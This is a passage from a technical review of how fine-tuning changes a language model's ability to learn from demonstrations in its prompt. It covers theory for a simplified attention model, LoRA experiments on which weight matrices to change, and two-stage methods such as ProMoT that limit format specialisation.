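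A model trained with demonstrations in its prompts may not learn to use them well. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested four open models on translation, database queries and another kind of language parsing. Models trained with randomly chosen demonstrations later gained little from closely related ones. Models trained with demonstrations similar to the test item did worse when no close match was available and were more likely to copy labels. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations corrected both problems. Copying could distort a flipped-label test, since a model that copies the label of the most similar review could seem to have learned the reversed rule.

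### Which weights to change

Fine-tuning without demonstrations might do less harm if it didn't change the weights that a model uses to learn from its prompt. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is true for a much simplified model, which has a single attention layer and omits the softmax function that normally converts attention scores into attention weights. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output, and the value matrix determines what information each part contributes.

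The model predicts a number y from a list x of d numbers, where y is θᵀx plus noise with variance σ², and the vector θ defines the task. In pretraining, the model sees demonstrations of many random tasks and learns to infer θ from the prompt. Fine-tuning then minimises its error on one target task, θ₀, using prompts with no demonstrations. The task −θ₀ reverses the sign of every answer, so it is the counterpart of flipped labels.

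If fine-tuning can change all the attention weights, the optimal solution removes the part of the query and key matrices that compares the test input with the demonstrations. Written out, the model's prediction after n demonstrations becomes

ŷ = [θ₀ᵀx + Σᵢ(θ₀ᵀxᵢ + yᵢ/c)] / (n + 1)

where c is a positive constant. With no demonstrations, this is θ₀ᵀx, the best possible answer on the target task. With demonstrations, the model averages over all of them equally, however similar they are to the test input. The demonstrations' inputs and answers average out to zero, and the test input's share of the total shrinks to 1/(n + 1). The prediction therefore approaches zero whatever the demonstrations show.

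If fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, the model can still compare inputs. As demonstrations accumulate, its prediction approaches

ŷ = wθᵀx + θ₀ᵀx/(d + 4)

where θ is the demonstrated task and w is the weight on the demonstrated answers. Fine-tuning without demonstrations doesn't determine w, but if pretraining used long prompts, the smallest change to the weights leaves it close to 1. The model then learns the demonstrated task almost perfectly and keeps a small remnant of the target task.

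The table gives the expected squared errors for d = 5, σ² = 0.1 and a target task of strength θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ = 1, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. The lowest possible error is 0.10, and a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.10. The errors for −θ₀ without demonstrations follow from the same set-up.

| Training | θ₀, no demonstrations | θ₀, unlimited | −θ₀, no demonstrations | −θ₀, unlimited |
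|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| All attention weights | 0.10 | 1.10 | 4.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 3.43 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix, with added loss | 0.32 | 0.10 | 3.43 | 0.15 |

After fine-tuning changes all the attention weights, demonstrations of the reversed task can reduce the error from 4.10 to 1.10 but no further, however many the prompt includes. They weaken the fine-tuned behavior without teaching the model the reversed rule. In a classification task, the equivalent would be a flipped-label curve that rises to 50% and stays there.

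After value-matrix tuning, more demonstrations remove nearly all of the excess error. What remains is 1/(d + 4)² of the target task's strength, which is about 1.2% when d is 5 and falls quickly as d grows. This remnant of the tuned task persists however long the prompt is, whereas a Bayesian learner's prior would lose all its influence as evidence accumulated.

The added loss in the last row also penalises errors on the target task when the prompt contains demonstrations. It lowers w to 1 − 1/(d + 4), so the demonstrated part and the remnant add up to exactly θ₀, which removes the excess error on the target task. On the reversed task, the remnant has the wrong sign, and the excess error is four times as large as without the added loss. Training a model to use demonstrations of one task can therefore make it slightly worse at using demonstrations of the opposite task.

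In this model too, a few demonstrations can increase error. Even the pretrained version does worse with 1 to d − 2 demonstrations than with none if the inputs vary equally in all directions. Its error then falls steadily as more are added.

Lee and colleagues trained models on the regression task, and the results matched the theory's predictions. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the original weights.

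| Matrices changed | Humanities, no demonstrations | Humanities, 7 demonstrations | Science and technology, 7 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Query, key and value | 69.3% | 66.1% | 66.7% |
| Value | 70.2% | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| Value, with added loss | 69.6% | 68.4% | 65.3% |
| Key | 66.4% | 69.1% | 74.1% |

The results broadly fit the theory. Changing only the value matrix gave the largest gain without demonstrations and reduced accuracy with them less than changing all three matrices did. The added loss helped slightly on humanities but lowered accuracy on science and technology by 6 points. Value-matrix tuning still lowered accuracy with demonstrations on humanities by 2.4 points. Changing only the key matrix caused a smaller drop there, but gave a much smaller gain without demonstrations. The test had only 1,000 questions across four subject areas, so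 some of these differences amount to only a few questions.

These questions also had their usual answers. In a test closer to learning a new mapping, Lee and colleagues had the models sort the questions by length instead of answering them. With seven demonstrations, the value-tuned model scored 47.8% and the fully tuned one 46.6%, a difference too small to support the theory by itself.

Another experiment gives some support for protecting attention. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested Llama-2-7B on two-class tasks with arbitrary labels. They measured how much accuracy fell when they swapped the labels in the demonstrations. A smaller drop means the model makes less use of the demonstrated mapping. The drop was 31 points before instruction tuning, 19 after tuning all the weights, and 30 after tuning with the attention weights frozen. The margins of error overlap,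 and freezing all the attention weights isn't the same as training only the value matrix, but the result is consistent with the damage occurring in attention.

He and Hu also tried rewarding the model directly for changing its attention when the demonstrations changed. The difference in attention rose almost to its maximum possible value. On the arbitrary-label test, the drop from swapping labels increased to 35 points, but on a separate question-answering test, correct and mismatched demonstrations gave practically the same results. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 37% to 28%. Much of the extra attention went to formatting and the text of the demonstrations instead of their labels, so rewarding attention to demonstrations is evidently not enough to make a model use them correctly.

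### Learning the answer format separately

Fine-tuning can also make demonstrations ineffective by teaching a model to give only one type of answer. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) call this format specialisation in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one text follows from another. After 300 steps, it answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, even though each prompt contained a worked trivia example.

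The model learned the format before the task. To show this, the researchers shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data, leaving only the format to learn. At the start of fine-tuning, the real and shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

ProMoT therefore trains in two stages. It first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, which learns most of the task's format. It then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with the prompt attached. For tasks with a different format, the user removes the soft prompt.

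With four demonstrations, the original model answered 19.0% of trivia questions correctly. Standard fine-tuning reduced this to 0.1%, but ProMoT kept it at 18.7% and did slightly better than standard fine-tuning on the target task. ProMoT only partly preserved English-to-German translation, where the score with four demonstrations fell from 8.8 before fine-tuning to 3.7 after ProMoT and to zero after standard fine-tuning.

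Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to four did not help the standard model with trivia. Adding a demonstration to every fine-tuning prompt did not help either, and left trivia accuracy at 0.03% with one demonstration. Those training demonstrations had the same "True" or "False" answers as the rest of the fine-tuning data, so the model could still learn to give only those answers. Symbol tuning avoids this by changing the labels from one prompt to the next.

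ProMoT's tests did not include flipped labels, and format specialisation is a different problem from a strong prior. When a model answers "True" after being asked to label a film review, the usual label and the flipped one have both lost probability to a third answer, and the log odds between them might not have changed. Flan-PaLM's near-zero scores with one "foo" and one "bar" demonstration may have been a mild case of the same problem. A method like ProMoT could plausibly prevent such failures without making flipped labels any easier to follow.

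Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, also try to limit this kind of specialisation. They found that teaching new facts to instruction-tuned models at least halved the length of their answers, and that answers failed more often the further their length drifted from the original. Their method records the original model's answers to some general instructions and keeps the model close to those answers during fine-tuning. This reduced the average drop in score on five general benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4. They did not measure whether it also preserves the effect of demonstrations.

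A more drastic option is to leave the original model unchanged. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) put a fine-tuned model's answer in the original model's prompt and let the original model write the final answer. The original model's general abilities stayed within 2.2 points of their usual level on average, and its task prior stayed the same because its weights did. But if the prompt also contained flipped demonstrations, the fine-tuned model's answer would probably count as evidence against them.
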